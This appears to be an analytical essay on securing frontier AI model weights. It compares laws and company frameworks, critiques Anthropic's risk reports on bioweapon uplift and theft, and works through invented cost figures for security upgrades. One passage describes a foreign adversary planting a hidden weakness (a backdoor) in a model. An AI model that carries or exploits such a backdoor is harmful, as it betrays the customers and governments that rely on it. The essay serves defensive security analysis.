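An outsider relying on published evidence would have to use the OC3 column for all the leading developers discussed earlier, because none has shown publicly that it would stop a well-funded criminal group. The default for a model with serious hacking ability would then be to delay training. A developer with good private test results could justify using the OC4 column, and so has a strong reason to show those results to an outside reviewer.

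Anthropic's actions in late 2026 resemble the OC4 entry for AI research. The company delayed its next model's pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company also set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, and was moving well over 100 people to work on security, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic said no security incident had prompted the delay.

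The delay does not protect the models Anthropic had already trained, though the restricted environments may. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which attackers the company would now stop. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders could check that progress more easily if Anthropic tied the decision to a specific test, such as whether a red team with OC4 resources failed to reach the weights.

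### What laws and company frameworks require

A rule about weight security may require a developer with inadequate security to raise its estimate of the risk, stop the activity, or merely plan to improve. The NIST draft described earlier recommends stopping, but it is voluntary.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to treating poorly secured weights as already stolen. Signing it is voluntary and gives a company one way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders not backed by a state. They have to protect a model, even a shelved one, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. They also have to keep the risk from theft acceptable, and may not go ahead with development or release if a model's overall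 risk is unacceptable. Inadequate security can therefore block development or release by raising the risk estimate. However, each company makes the first judgement about what risk is acceptable, which weakens the Code.

The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This follows the logic of marginal risk, but a company that compared only average scores might wrongly claim the exemption for a model that outperforms every downloadable model at a single dangerous task.

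California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that internal risk to the state. The law therefore covers models before release, but it sets no minimum level of security. It treats theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a company need not report a theft by an intelligence service under that heading if no one is killed or injured.

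OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets safeguard requirements by capability. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards, including security controls, before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified a suitable standard for them. The main check on High models therefore comes after the weights exist, which is late if a thief could use them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so these requirements may have changed.

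In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could help novices with biological weapons and higher levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Google DeepMind recommended these levels for the whole field and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what other companies did. SL2 is low for a biological threat if stolen weights could spread, because by RAND's definitions a criminal group could probably steal weights protected at that level.

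| Text | Effect of inadequate security | Earliest point at which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft | Recommends blocking development | Before training |
| EU Code of Practice | Raises the risk estimate; can block development or release | During development |
| SB 53 | Has to be addressed in a published framework; no minimum standard | Before release |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Blocks deployment at High and development at Critical | Deployment, or development for Critical models |
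| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Mainly triggers a plan to reach the recommended level | When a model nears a capability threshold |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Triggers a plan; blocks development only in certain competitive situations | When Anthropic observes or expects the capability |

Anthropic has proposed rules for everyone that are stricter than any of these laws. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that developers should secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test their defences regularly and share details with a government agency on request. The company also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous deployments. By November, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to stop training too, and Sellitto said that risk assessments should cover models at the start of training. If governments adopted these proposals, the first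 check would come before there were any trained weights to steal.

### How Anthropic's own commitment changed

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The October 2024 version of the policy still barred training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, but allowed more flexibility about what counted as adequate. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to prevent theft so that it no longer covered some insiders.

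Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) ended the general promise. It separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 changed the AI research threshold and some rules about risk reports but kept the separation.

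Anthropic recommends much stronger protection against weight theft for developers in general than it plans for itself. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. It says this would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For its own models of this kind, it plans protection at least as strong as its existing ASL-3, which it did not design to stop states that target the company. For AI that greatly speeds up AI research, it again recommends about SL4, but it plans to fund ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its AI development and use AI to search those records for threats.

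Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. The safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible to achieve without help. For example, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

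The illustration is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's own recommendations call for about SL4, which RAND did not rule out in 2024. SL4 may still be too expensive or slow for one company, but that doesn't make it impossible. More importantly, a theft is no less harmful because a company can't stop a state from committing it. Under presumed exposure, being unable to prevent the theft is a reason not to train the model if the harm would be unacceptable. Anthropic answers that stopping while competitors continue could make the world less safe, so the case for the change depends mostly on that argument.

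The critics think Anthropic gave up the most important part of its policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose complaints appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair point about what the old text allowed, but a company that must revise a public promise before breaking it faces consequences for doing so, and Anthropic now has fewer such promises.

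Anthropic's rules for its risk reports also exempt some unreleased models. Under version 3.4, a report has to cover an internal model only if staff are already using it and it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The rule therefore doesn't cover a model that nobody uses yet, or an internal model whose main new danger is that a thief could use it to design a weapon. Anthropic may include such models voluntarily, but a policy that presumed poorly secured weights had already been stolen would require it to.

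### Whether one developer's delay makes a difference

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and that the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument also applies to theft, since a state that can't steal one company's model may be able to steal another's.

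Suppose three developers have equally capable models and a state has an independent 30 per cent chance of stealing each one. The chance that it steals at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If one developer had never trained its model, the chance would be 51 per cent. That developer would have eliminated its own 30 per cent risk of theft but lowered the state's overall chance by only about 15 points. If the other two models each had a 90 per cent chance of being stolen, not training the third would lower the overall chance by only 0.3 points, from 99.3 to 99 per cent.

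The objection is strong when rivals have equally good models and terrible security, but much weaker when the developer has a clear lead, because a thief couldn't steal an equivalent model elsewhere. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them.

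Both conditions are hard to meet. A developer rarely has clear evidence about what its rivals will soon finish, and a short lead doesn't allow enough time to build security that can keep out a state. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical in which the company has a two-month lead, and offers a guess that a pause might cost it $2 billion a day in market value. Over two months, that would be about $120 billion. The figure is speculative, but it gives some idea of the pressure on executives to decide that the lead has gone.

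Any developer can use the competitive argument, and it becomes a problem when all of them do. In the example with three companies, each can say that its own restraint would lower the state's chance by only 15 percentage points, although restraint by all three could remove the full 66 per cent. That is a good case for binding rules. Meanwhile, Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of the argument. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

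One developer's delay could also matter through its influence on other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of them. If he is right, a company that delayed training until it had better security might also push its rivals to improve theirs. Amodei thinks this influence is strongest for the leading company, so a long delay would weaken it, but he accepts that a company that is behind can still have some influence.

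Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei acknowledges, and other ways to protect it. Theft weakens Amodei's argument further. If a developer races to build a model before a rival state does but can't stop that state from stealing it, the developer may help the state get the model sooner, though the state would still need enough chips to use it well.

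Delaying a model to improve security can increase its developer's expected lead. Suppose a new model would put its developer 12 months ahead of a rival state, but the state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing it at once and wiping out the lead. The expected lead is 0.7 × 12, or 8.4 months. If the developer first spends six weeks improving its security, the lead shrinks to 10.5 months. But if that work cuts the chance of theft to 15 per cent, the expected lead rises to about 8.9 months. With these invented figures, the delay increases the expected lead if it brings the chance of theft below 20 per cent.

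## Deciding how much to spend on security

Under presumed exposure, planners assume that every class of attacker has stolen the weights unless the developer's security demonstrably stops that class. A developer deciding whether to buy better security therefore has to ask whether it would demonstrably stop another class of attacker, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, for example in making a stolen copy less dangerous.

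### Why the credit comes in steps

Suppose a company spends a year hardening its network against criminal gangs but does nothing about employees a gang could bribe. The OC3 class of attackers includes insiders, so the company still can't mark that class as stopped, and its risk assessment stays the same. The assessment improves only when the company closes the last serious gap and has evidence to prove it, and it then reflects all the earlier work at once.

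Security depends partly on the easiest route left open, since network defences can't stop a bribe. Suppose a gang has a 30 per cent chance of getting the weights through the network and a 25 per cent chance of getting them through a bribed employee, and it tries only the easier route. Cutting the network risk to 5 per cent lowers the gang's overall chance only from 30 to 25 per cent, because it switches to bribery. Cutting the bribery risk to 5 per cent as well lowers the overall chance to 5 per cent.

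But if a gang tries both routes, and the routes are independent, its chance of success falls from about 48 per cent to 29 per cent after the network upgrade, and to 10 per cent after the company also deals with bribery. The two steps reduce the chance by about the same amount, so the rule is wrong to count the first as worthless.

The attacker classes are also less distinct than the rule implies. RAND describes them as thresholds along a continuum of capability. A gang slightly weaker than OC3 may fail against defences that a full OC3 team would get through, so an unfinished upgrade can prevent some thefts even if it doesn't rule out theft by any whole class.

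### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. Small extremist groups would cause a loss of 400 if they had a certain model, organised crime would cause 150, and leading states would cause 50. The developer's security stops only the small groups, so the developer presumes that criminals and states have the model and expects them to cause a loss of 200.

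The developer can buy a security upgrade for 60 that would stop organised crime. It can also spend 40 to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which halves all losses after theft. The upgrade alone is the cheapest choice, with a total of 110 (60 spent and 50 lost to states). Filtering alone comes to 140. Buying both comes to 125, because once the upgrade has stopped the criminals, filtering costs 40 and saves only 25.

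If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a state's copy reaches the small groups, the expected loss rises by 40. The upgrade can't prevent this, because the small groups get the model from the state without breaking into the developer's systems. The expected loss with the upgrade is now 90. Filtering halves that, saving 45 at a cost of 40, so buying both becomes the cheapest choice.

| Choice | Presumed exposure | Presumed exposure, with the leak | Theft probabilities, without the leak |
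|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 240 | **49** |
| Security upgrade | **110** | 150 | 97 |
| Data filtering | 140 | 160 | 64.5 |
| Both | 125 | **145** | 118.5 |

### How theft probabilities reverse the answer

The last column replaces the presumption with probabilities. The small groups have a 1 per cent chance of getting the model, organised crime 10 per cent and leading states 60 per cent. The upgrade cuts organised crime's chance to 2 per cent. Without the leak, the expected loss is 4 + 15 + 30, or 49. The upgrade would save 12 but cost 60, and filtering would save 24.5 but cost 40, so neither is worth its cost.

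The model, the attackers and the prices are the same in every column. The answer changes because presumed exposure counts a 10 per cent chance of theft as 100 per cent, and the 2 per cent chance that remains after the upgrade as zero. The upgrade therefore appears to save 150, when the expected saving is 12.

A developer could therefore justify very different budgets by choosing a different default. A reviewer can test the choice by asking whether what it implies is plausible. The upgrade pays for itself only if it lowers the criminals' chance of theft by at least 40 percentage points, since 40 per cent of 150 is 60. A developer that buys it because of the presumption is acting as if the upgrade achieves a reduction at least that large.

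Presuming exposure isn't always the cautious choice. For a model this dangerous, wrongly buying the upgrade is a more expensive mistake than wrongly skipping it. If the criminals' chance of getting the weights is really 10 per cent, the upgrade costs 48 more than it saves. If their chance is 60 per cent and the upgrade would cut it to 2 per cent, not buying it leaves the developer only 27 worse off.

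The default matters less for a much more dangerous model. If every loss in the example were more than ten times as large, buying both would be cheapest whether or not the probabilities were used. Adding the leak to the last column raises the expected loss to about 73, and filtering then nearly pays for itself. It would be worth its cost if the chance of a leak were above about 13 per cent.

A developer can still assume that poorly secured weights have been stolen when deciding which thefts an assessment covers. But that assumption is a poor way to set a budget if the developer has even rough estimates of the probability of theft and an outsider has checked them. If nobody can narrow the range of probabilities, the developer should calculate the totals at both ends and see whether the decision changes.

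The rule can also lead a developer to spend too little. Suppose another measure costs 5 and cuts the states' chance of theft from 60 to 40 per cent. It saves 10 directly and another 8 by making the leak less likely. A developer that presumes exposure would count none of this saving, because the states are still on the exposed list.

Large steps also tempt a developer to exaggerate its security. In the example, marking organised crime as "stopped" lowers the estimated loss by 150, and finding a lenient reviewer costs less than upgrading. GovAI describes a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

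### What SL4 and SL5 would take

SL4 and SL5 are the upgrades that matter most for states. RAND's checklists for them include all the measures from lower levels, and the cost and effort rise significantly with each level.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network |
| People | Advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors | Supervised physical access for everyone |
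| Suppliers | Audits of the hardware in staff devices; strict lists of permitted software | Hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |
| Independent layers of security | Four | Eight |
| Conflicts with other work | Preventing leaks comes before other goals | Nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault |

RAND exempts models in production from SL5's isolation because customers reach them over the internet. It says serving customers at SL5 needs more research and development, and recommends a new kind of secure device built for machine learning. A company could therefore isolate its internal models years before it can protect the ones it sells in the same way.

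Public cost estimates are rough. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs", but they aren't meant to stop states that target the company. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said the estimate wasn't well calibrated. He thought companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, or in some cases SL4, but not to SL5.

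Nevo, who led the RAND study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them and run them with companies. Small pilot facilities would come first, able to run models but not train them from scratch. They could also take in a model whose dangers were discovered only after training.

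Suppose such a facility costs $30 billion and lasts ten years, or $3 billion a year before running costs. If it cuts the chance of theft by a leading state from 60 to 10 per cent, it pays for itself when the state's possession of the models would cause more than $6 billion of harm a year. The theft of the model in the earlier example would cause far less harm than that, but the theft of one that could greatly speed up a rival's weapons or AI research might cause more.

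The company and the public would reach different answers here. Nevo points out that AI companies bear only a fraction of the possible harm, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. If a company bore a tenth of the harm in the facility example, it would build the facility only if the total harm exceeded $60 billion a year. This is the best argument for public money or binding rules at the higher security levels.

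### Designs and deadlines since 2025

The most detailed work on SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. In the talk *Security* that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted US AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026 the project had a technical track of 100 people and a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they want a company to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

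The draft describes a network with no outside connections, where a developer would train models and run them internally. The weights would sit in "enclaves" inside this network, each occupying a single building. A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave would slow theft even if every other defence failed. Staff would have to carry any data beyond that limit out on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

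Some of the parts the draft calls for don't exist yet, such as AI chips that can protect the weights even after an intruder has taken over the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on that computer's main processor for some of this protection, and chip makers' commercial security guarantees exclude physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to give chip makers their requirements while chips are still being designed. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

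Official standards are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) was published for NIST in July as a first public draft. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes it as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. A standard based on RAND's security levels could eventually give outsiders a firmer basis for checking a company's security than the company's own description, but publishing the standard won't show that any particular company meets it.

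Existing standards also leave out some costs of running AI chips at scale. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain an intrusion. If a cluster costs $1 billion a year, shutting it down for three days to investigate an alert wastes about $8 million. A company that hasn't budgeted for this may leave the machines running while an intruder is still inside.

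In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic plans to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, though it may change this goal. Anthropic also says there that security depends on the weakest link. By that reasoning, the unfinished minority could let in a gang or a state, so which items are left until last matters more than the share completed. The deadline is at least seven months after Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

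Anthropic's work on isolated networks is behind its original schedule. Its *Previous goals* describes a project to build a very small imitation of a research environment under extreme security, and to estimate its cost and timeline. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for the first phase from that month to September so that staff could concentrate on general hardening. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

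By October, Anthropic had built prototypes, tested workloads in them and listed the controls it would need. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had done little on the physical security that an SL5 system would also need. This is more encouraging than the May statement. A prototype can show that staff can work in isolation, but a state might still be able to break in.

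A developer that waits until it needs SL5 will probably be too late. Suppose it could spend $1 billion now on the parts that take years, such as buildings and chip features, and another $3 billion later to finish if SL5 turned out to be necessary, in which case SL5 would avert $10 billion of harm. The early spending pays for itself if the chance of needing SL5 is above one in seven. RAND similarly says that a company which must reach several levels within a few years may have to start on the slowest measures early, although it generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next.

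Even a six-month switch to SL5 could take too long. If open models catch up with a new model in four to seven months, a state that steals it during the switch could use it for most or all of that time. To prevent this, the company would have to start the switch about six months before it finishes the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

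### Whether strict security slows safety research

Strict security can hinder safety research, and the security budget doesn't show this harm. Safety researchers often need the newest model so they can retrain it to see how its behaviour changes, study its internal workings and test monitoring systems against it. Under the draft SL5 standard, anyone who needs direct access to the weights would work inside an enclave that runs only tested and signed code. A researcher who now changes a program ten times in an afternoon might have to wait for approval each time. Limits on outgoing data could also stop researchers from exporting large recordings of a model's internal activity, since these might reveal too much about the weights.

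Safety work may suffer more than other research, because much of it has to use the most capable model available. There would also be fewer people to discuss results with. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They disagreed just as sharply about limits on how fast data can leave, which some thought would barely affect legitimate work and others said would severely damage it.

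How much strict security slows research depends on how many researchers need the weights themselves. RAND suggests interfaces that let people work with a model without being able to copy it. Suppose strict security halves the output of anyone who handles raw weights. If a fifth of a safety team needs them and the rest can use such an interface, the team loses 10 per cent of its output, compared with half if everyone needs them. A company can greatly reduce the slowdown by building good interfaces first.

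Even a modest slowdown in research could change a spending decision. In the invented example with the leak, buying both measures beats filtering alone by $15 million a year. If the upgrade also slowed research, and the delay cost more than that, filtering alone would be the better choice. Anthropic's prototypes were meant to measure such slowdowns, but its October update gives no figure. Publishing one would help other companies and probably wouldn't help a thief much.

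The slowdown is a good reason not to put every model under SL5, but a weaker reason to leave the most dangerous ones exposed. Theft also makes safety research less useful, because its fixes never reach the stolen copy.

### Why guard a model that is presumed stolen

A developer that assumes a state already has its model still has good reason to spend money on security. It presumes exposure only to the classes of attacker it can't stop, and security can still keep out the others. In the first version of the invented example, dropping security altogether would let small groups get the model as well, and the expected loss would rise from 200 to 600.

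If fewer thieves get the weights, the weights are also less likely to spread further. If two states each hold a stolen copy and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing it to small groups, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. Security that stops one of the two states from stealing the weights cuts this to 10 per cent.

Delaying a theft is valuable even if the thief eventually succeeds, because it shortens the thief's lead over open models and gives software maintainers more time to fix flaws.

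Much security spending also protects future models. A state that stole this year's model doesn't have next year's, and the same buildings, staff vetting and secure chips can protect both. But guarding the next model's weights will achieve less if a rival learns enough of the developer's techniques to build that model itself.

An intruder may also want to change the model. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system to exploit in a war. A state that already has a copy could still plant one in the original, which customers and perhaps the government rely on. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether its models' answers come from a particular set of weights, and the work has already caught one harmless fault. Presumed exposure leaves out the value of preventing sabotage, so a budget based on theft alone will be too small.

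The objection is right about a model whose weights are freely available. RAND says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Trying to keep stolen weights secret would likewise have no value after a thief had published them. The developer should then stop paying to keep that model secret and spend the money on protecting its next one and on defences outside the model.

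## Checking a published risk assessment against the rule

A developer can describe its security honestly and still base a reassuring conclusion on safeguards that a thief would leave behind. Six questions help a reviewer find out whether a published assessment does this:

1. Which attackers does the company say its security would stop, and what is the evidence?
2. For each attacker it leaves out, does it estimate the harm that attacker could do with the weights, after further training and with good tools?
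3. Does it consider a first thief who sells, publishes or loses the copy?
4. Does it list every other way to use the model without its safeguards?
5. Has the company changed its thresholds since the last assessment, and would the old wording have given a different answer?
6. What has the company redacted, and has anyone independent read it?

An unanswered question doesn't mean that the risk is high. It means that the company hasn't yet shown it to be low.

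Anthropic's risk reports suit this exercise because each one describes both what the company's models can do and how well the company protects them. The reports cover all of its models, including those that only its staff use, while a system card describes one model at release. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and the second, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August.

The reports rate four kinds of catastrophic risk: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, harmful actions by the models themselves, and automated research. A post on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that offensive hacking has no chapter or formal rating, although it caused more of the August report's changes than anything else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough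 to qualify, but finds the omission odd. The omission is a serious gap under presumed exposure, because breaking into networks is one of the first things an intelligence service might do with a stolen model.

### Three arguments in the February report

Anthropic used a different argument for each combination of model and weapon.

| What Anthropic assessed | Main reason for a low rating | Does the reason survive theft? |
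|---|---|---|
| Weaker models and known weapons | They give little help even to someone with full access | Yes, if hostile training wouldn't add much |
| Stronger models and known weapons | Classifiers, vetting of users and security | Only for attackers that the security stops |
| All models and novel weapons | They aren't capable enough | Yes, until a more capable model arrives |

The weaker models include Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which get only basic (ASL-2) protection. Anthropic says they contribute little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to attackers. This is presumed exposure in practice, although Anthropic doesn't call it that. If the claim is right, whether anyone has stolen these models makes little difference to catastrophic risk.

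The best evidence for the claim is a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, or 1.7 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for stronger (ASL-3) protection. The ratio for Claude Opus 4 was about 2.5, but that model got the stronger protection anyway.

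However, a thief could also train the models further for harmful uses, and the weapons sections of the report don't describe any tests of this. On one long virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, close enough to the 0.8 threshold for stronger protection that a small gain from further training could take it past. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is somewhat reassuring, because most of that model's gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Anthropic could test this by fine-tuning Haiku 4.5 on virology and repeating the task.

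### Stolen weights and known weapons

For the stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists eight ways in which a person or small group might get lasting help with a known weapon. It considers a publicly known jailbreak the most likely. Two of the eight involve stolen weights. In one, the person or group seeking help steals the model, which Anthropic believes would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers". In the other, someone else steals it and makes a version without safeguards widely available.

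The argument about direct theft is reasonable under presumed exposure. The attackers here are individuals and small groups with limited resources, whom Anthropic designed its security to stop. Its public evidence that it can stop amateurs and lone professionals is fairly good, as shown in the earlier table of attackers. The February report adds a list of ten controls, including hourly re-authentication for the most privileged accounts and a rule that rejects stolen credentials used from outside approved networks. The list includes no results from attempted break-ins, so it offers little evidence on whether an organised criminal group would fail.

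The argument about a widely available copy is weaker. Anthropic calls this route unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and the thief would have to distribute the model without the company noticing and shutting it down. But the first thief could be a different kind of attacker from the group that wants the weapon, including one that Anthropic's security isn't meant to stop, such as a state that targets the company. Anthropic can't cite the difficulty of theft as a reason for a low estimate when the thief is one of those attackers.

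Anthropic might well be able to shut down a public service that ran its model, since the service would need dozens of expensive chips in a building that somebody owns. But it could not recall files that people had already downloaded, and it might never hear about a thief who passed the model privately to one group. The report may cover such a private transfer in the one route of the eight that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic also redacted part of its reasoning about shutdowns.

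The route through a first thief could easily matter more. In the invented figures used earlier, a state had a 30 per cent chance of stealing the model and a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its copy to others. That makes a 1.5 per cent chance that others get the weights through the state in the first year, compared with a 1 per cent chance that a small extremist group steals them itself. Anthropic may still be right that both are unlikely, but its published argument covers theft by the group, the smaller risk in this example, much better.

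The February report is also inconsistent about which states its security claims cover. The weapons section excludes all attackers with state backing. One appendix excludes only state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten groups with state-level resources and certain insiders. Another appendix excludes states that can, for example, develop new chains of zero-days. If a state came across the weights during a broad hacking campaign, one part of the report would exclude it and another would apparently cover it. A reviewer should take the broadest exclusion and presume that every state could have the model.

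### Novel weapons and the attackers left out

For new weapons, Anthropic worries about different attackers, namely moderately well-resourced programmes with expert staff, including secret ones that governments may be running in breach of international treaties. These are often organisations that Anthropic's security isn't meant to stop, or they could get help from such organisations. The difficulty of stealing the weights is therefore a poor argument that the risk is low, and Anthropic didn't rely on it in February.

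Anthropic argued instead that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to give such a programme substantial help. It had not extended its classifiers to cover everything this threat might involve, partly because doing so could block valuable medical research. The low rating therefore hardly depended on safeguards that wouldn't come with stolen weights. Anthropic also gave an argument that holds whether or not anyone steals the weights, which was that a catastrophe would require several unlikely steps in a row: a well-funded attempt, success in the laboratory, and then use of the weapon.

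The test results were mixed. Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent on questions about engineering harmless organisms, while people with PhDs scored 14 per cent. It passed the upper threshold on three of six computational tasks involving pathogens. Specialists who questioned it over two days found it useful for summarising papers and producing ideas quickly, but it invented citations and struggled to tell good ideas from implausible ones. The most reassuring result came from a trial in which PhD-level scientists wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. These averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic would treat an average of 1.8 or more as grounds for ruling out the danger.

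These results are for the model as Anthropic trained it, and a weapons programme might have a more capable version. Anthropic had removed some training data to reduce dangerous abilities, which it says somewhat hampered the model in these tests. It also says a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Presumed exposure is meant to catch this problem, which Anthropic identified, but its assessment includes no test of a model with the knowledge restored.

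Such a test might not have changed the February conclusion. To bring the average down to 1.8, fine-tuning on the missing documents would have had to eliminate about two-thirds of the critical failures, which seems unlikely. But the missing test would matter more as models improved and the margin shrank.

### What changed as the models improved

By June, the argument from lack of capability was harder to make. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while CB-2 covers novel weapons. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic judged the model to have reached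 only CB-1 but introduced protections for both thresholds. The post proposes adding warning levels between the thresholds because companies already make many of their decisions in that range.

Anthropic also changed what CB-2 means. In February, the threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel weapons of extreme destructive power. By August, according to The Next Web, it covered a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

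The wording affects how much protection against theft is recommended, because Anthropic recommends about SL4 security for a model past the threshold, which is more than its own security is designed to provide. The old wording would arguably have triggered that recommendation, since a model that gives significant uplift sounds much like one that can significantly help. This isn't certain, because the old wording also required the help to lead to weapons far more damaging than any past catastrophe, including COVID-19.

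Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the new threshold. A funded programme can already hire competent scientists, but Anthropic thinks a shortage of people with the rarest skills holds it back. A model would remove that limit by replacing the missing experts, but not by helping ordinary scientists read faster. The new wording is also more specific. Mowshowitz accepts replacing experts as a sensible main scenario, but worries about considering nothing else. A programme might also succeed because a model catches its mistakes or lets it try ten approaches in the time one used to take.

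A threshold can usefully trigger a policy, but it is a poor way to estimate harm because everything below it counts as roughly zero. For a very destructive weapon, even a little uplift can matter. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a state able to run a copy of a model has a 30 per cent chance of stealing it and a 1 per cent chance of attempting a weapon that would do that much damage. If the model raises the attempt's chance of success by half a percentage point, the theft adds about $240 million of expected harm. A developer might reasonably accept that risk, but it should be able to say that it is accepting it.

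It is unclear whether Anthropic has estimated what a weapons programme could do with stolen weights. Neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web describes one. ai.rud.is reports that the August rating for novel weapons stayed at "low", with substantial uncertainty, and that the security still isn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. A reviewer should look for an estimate in the August report, because the security argument can't replace it.

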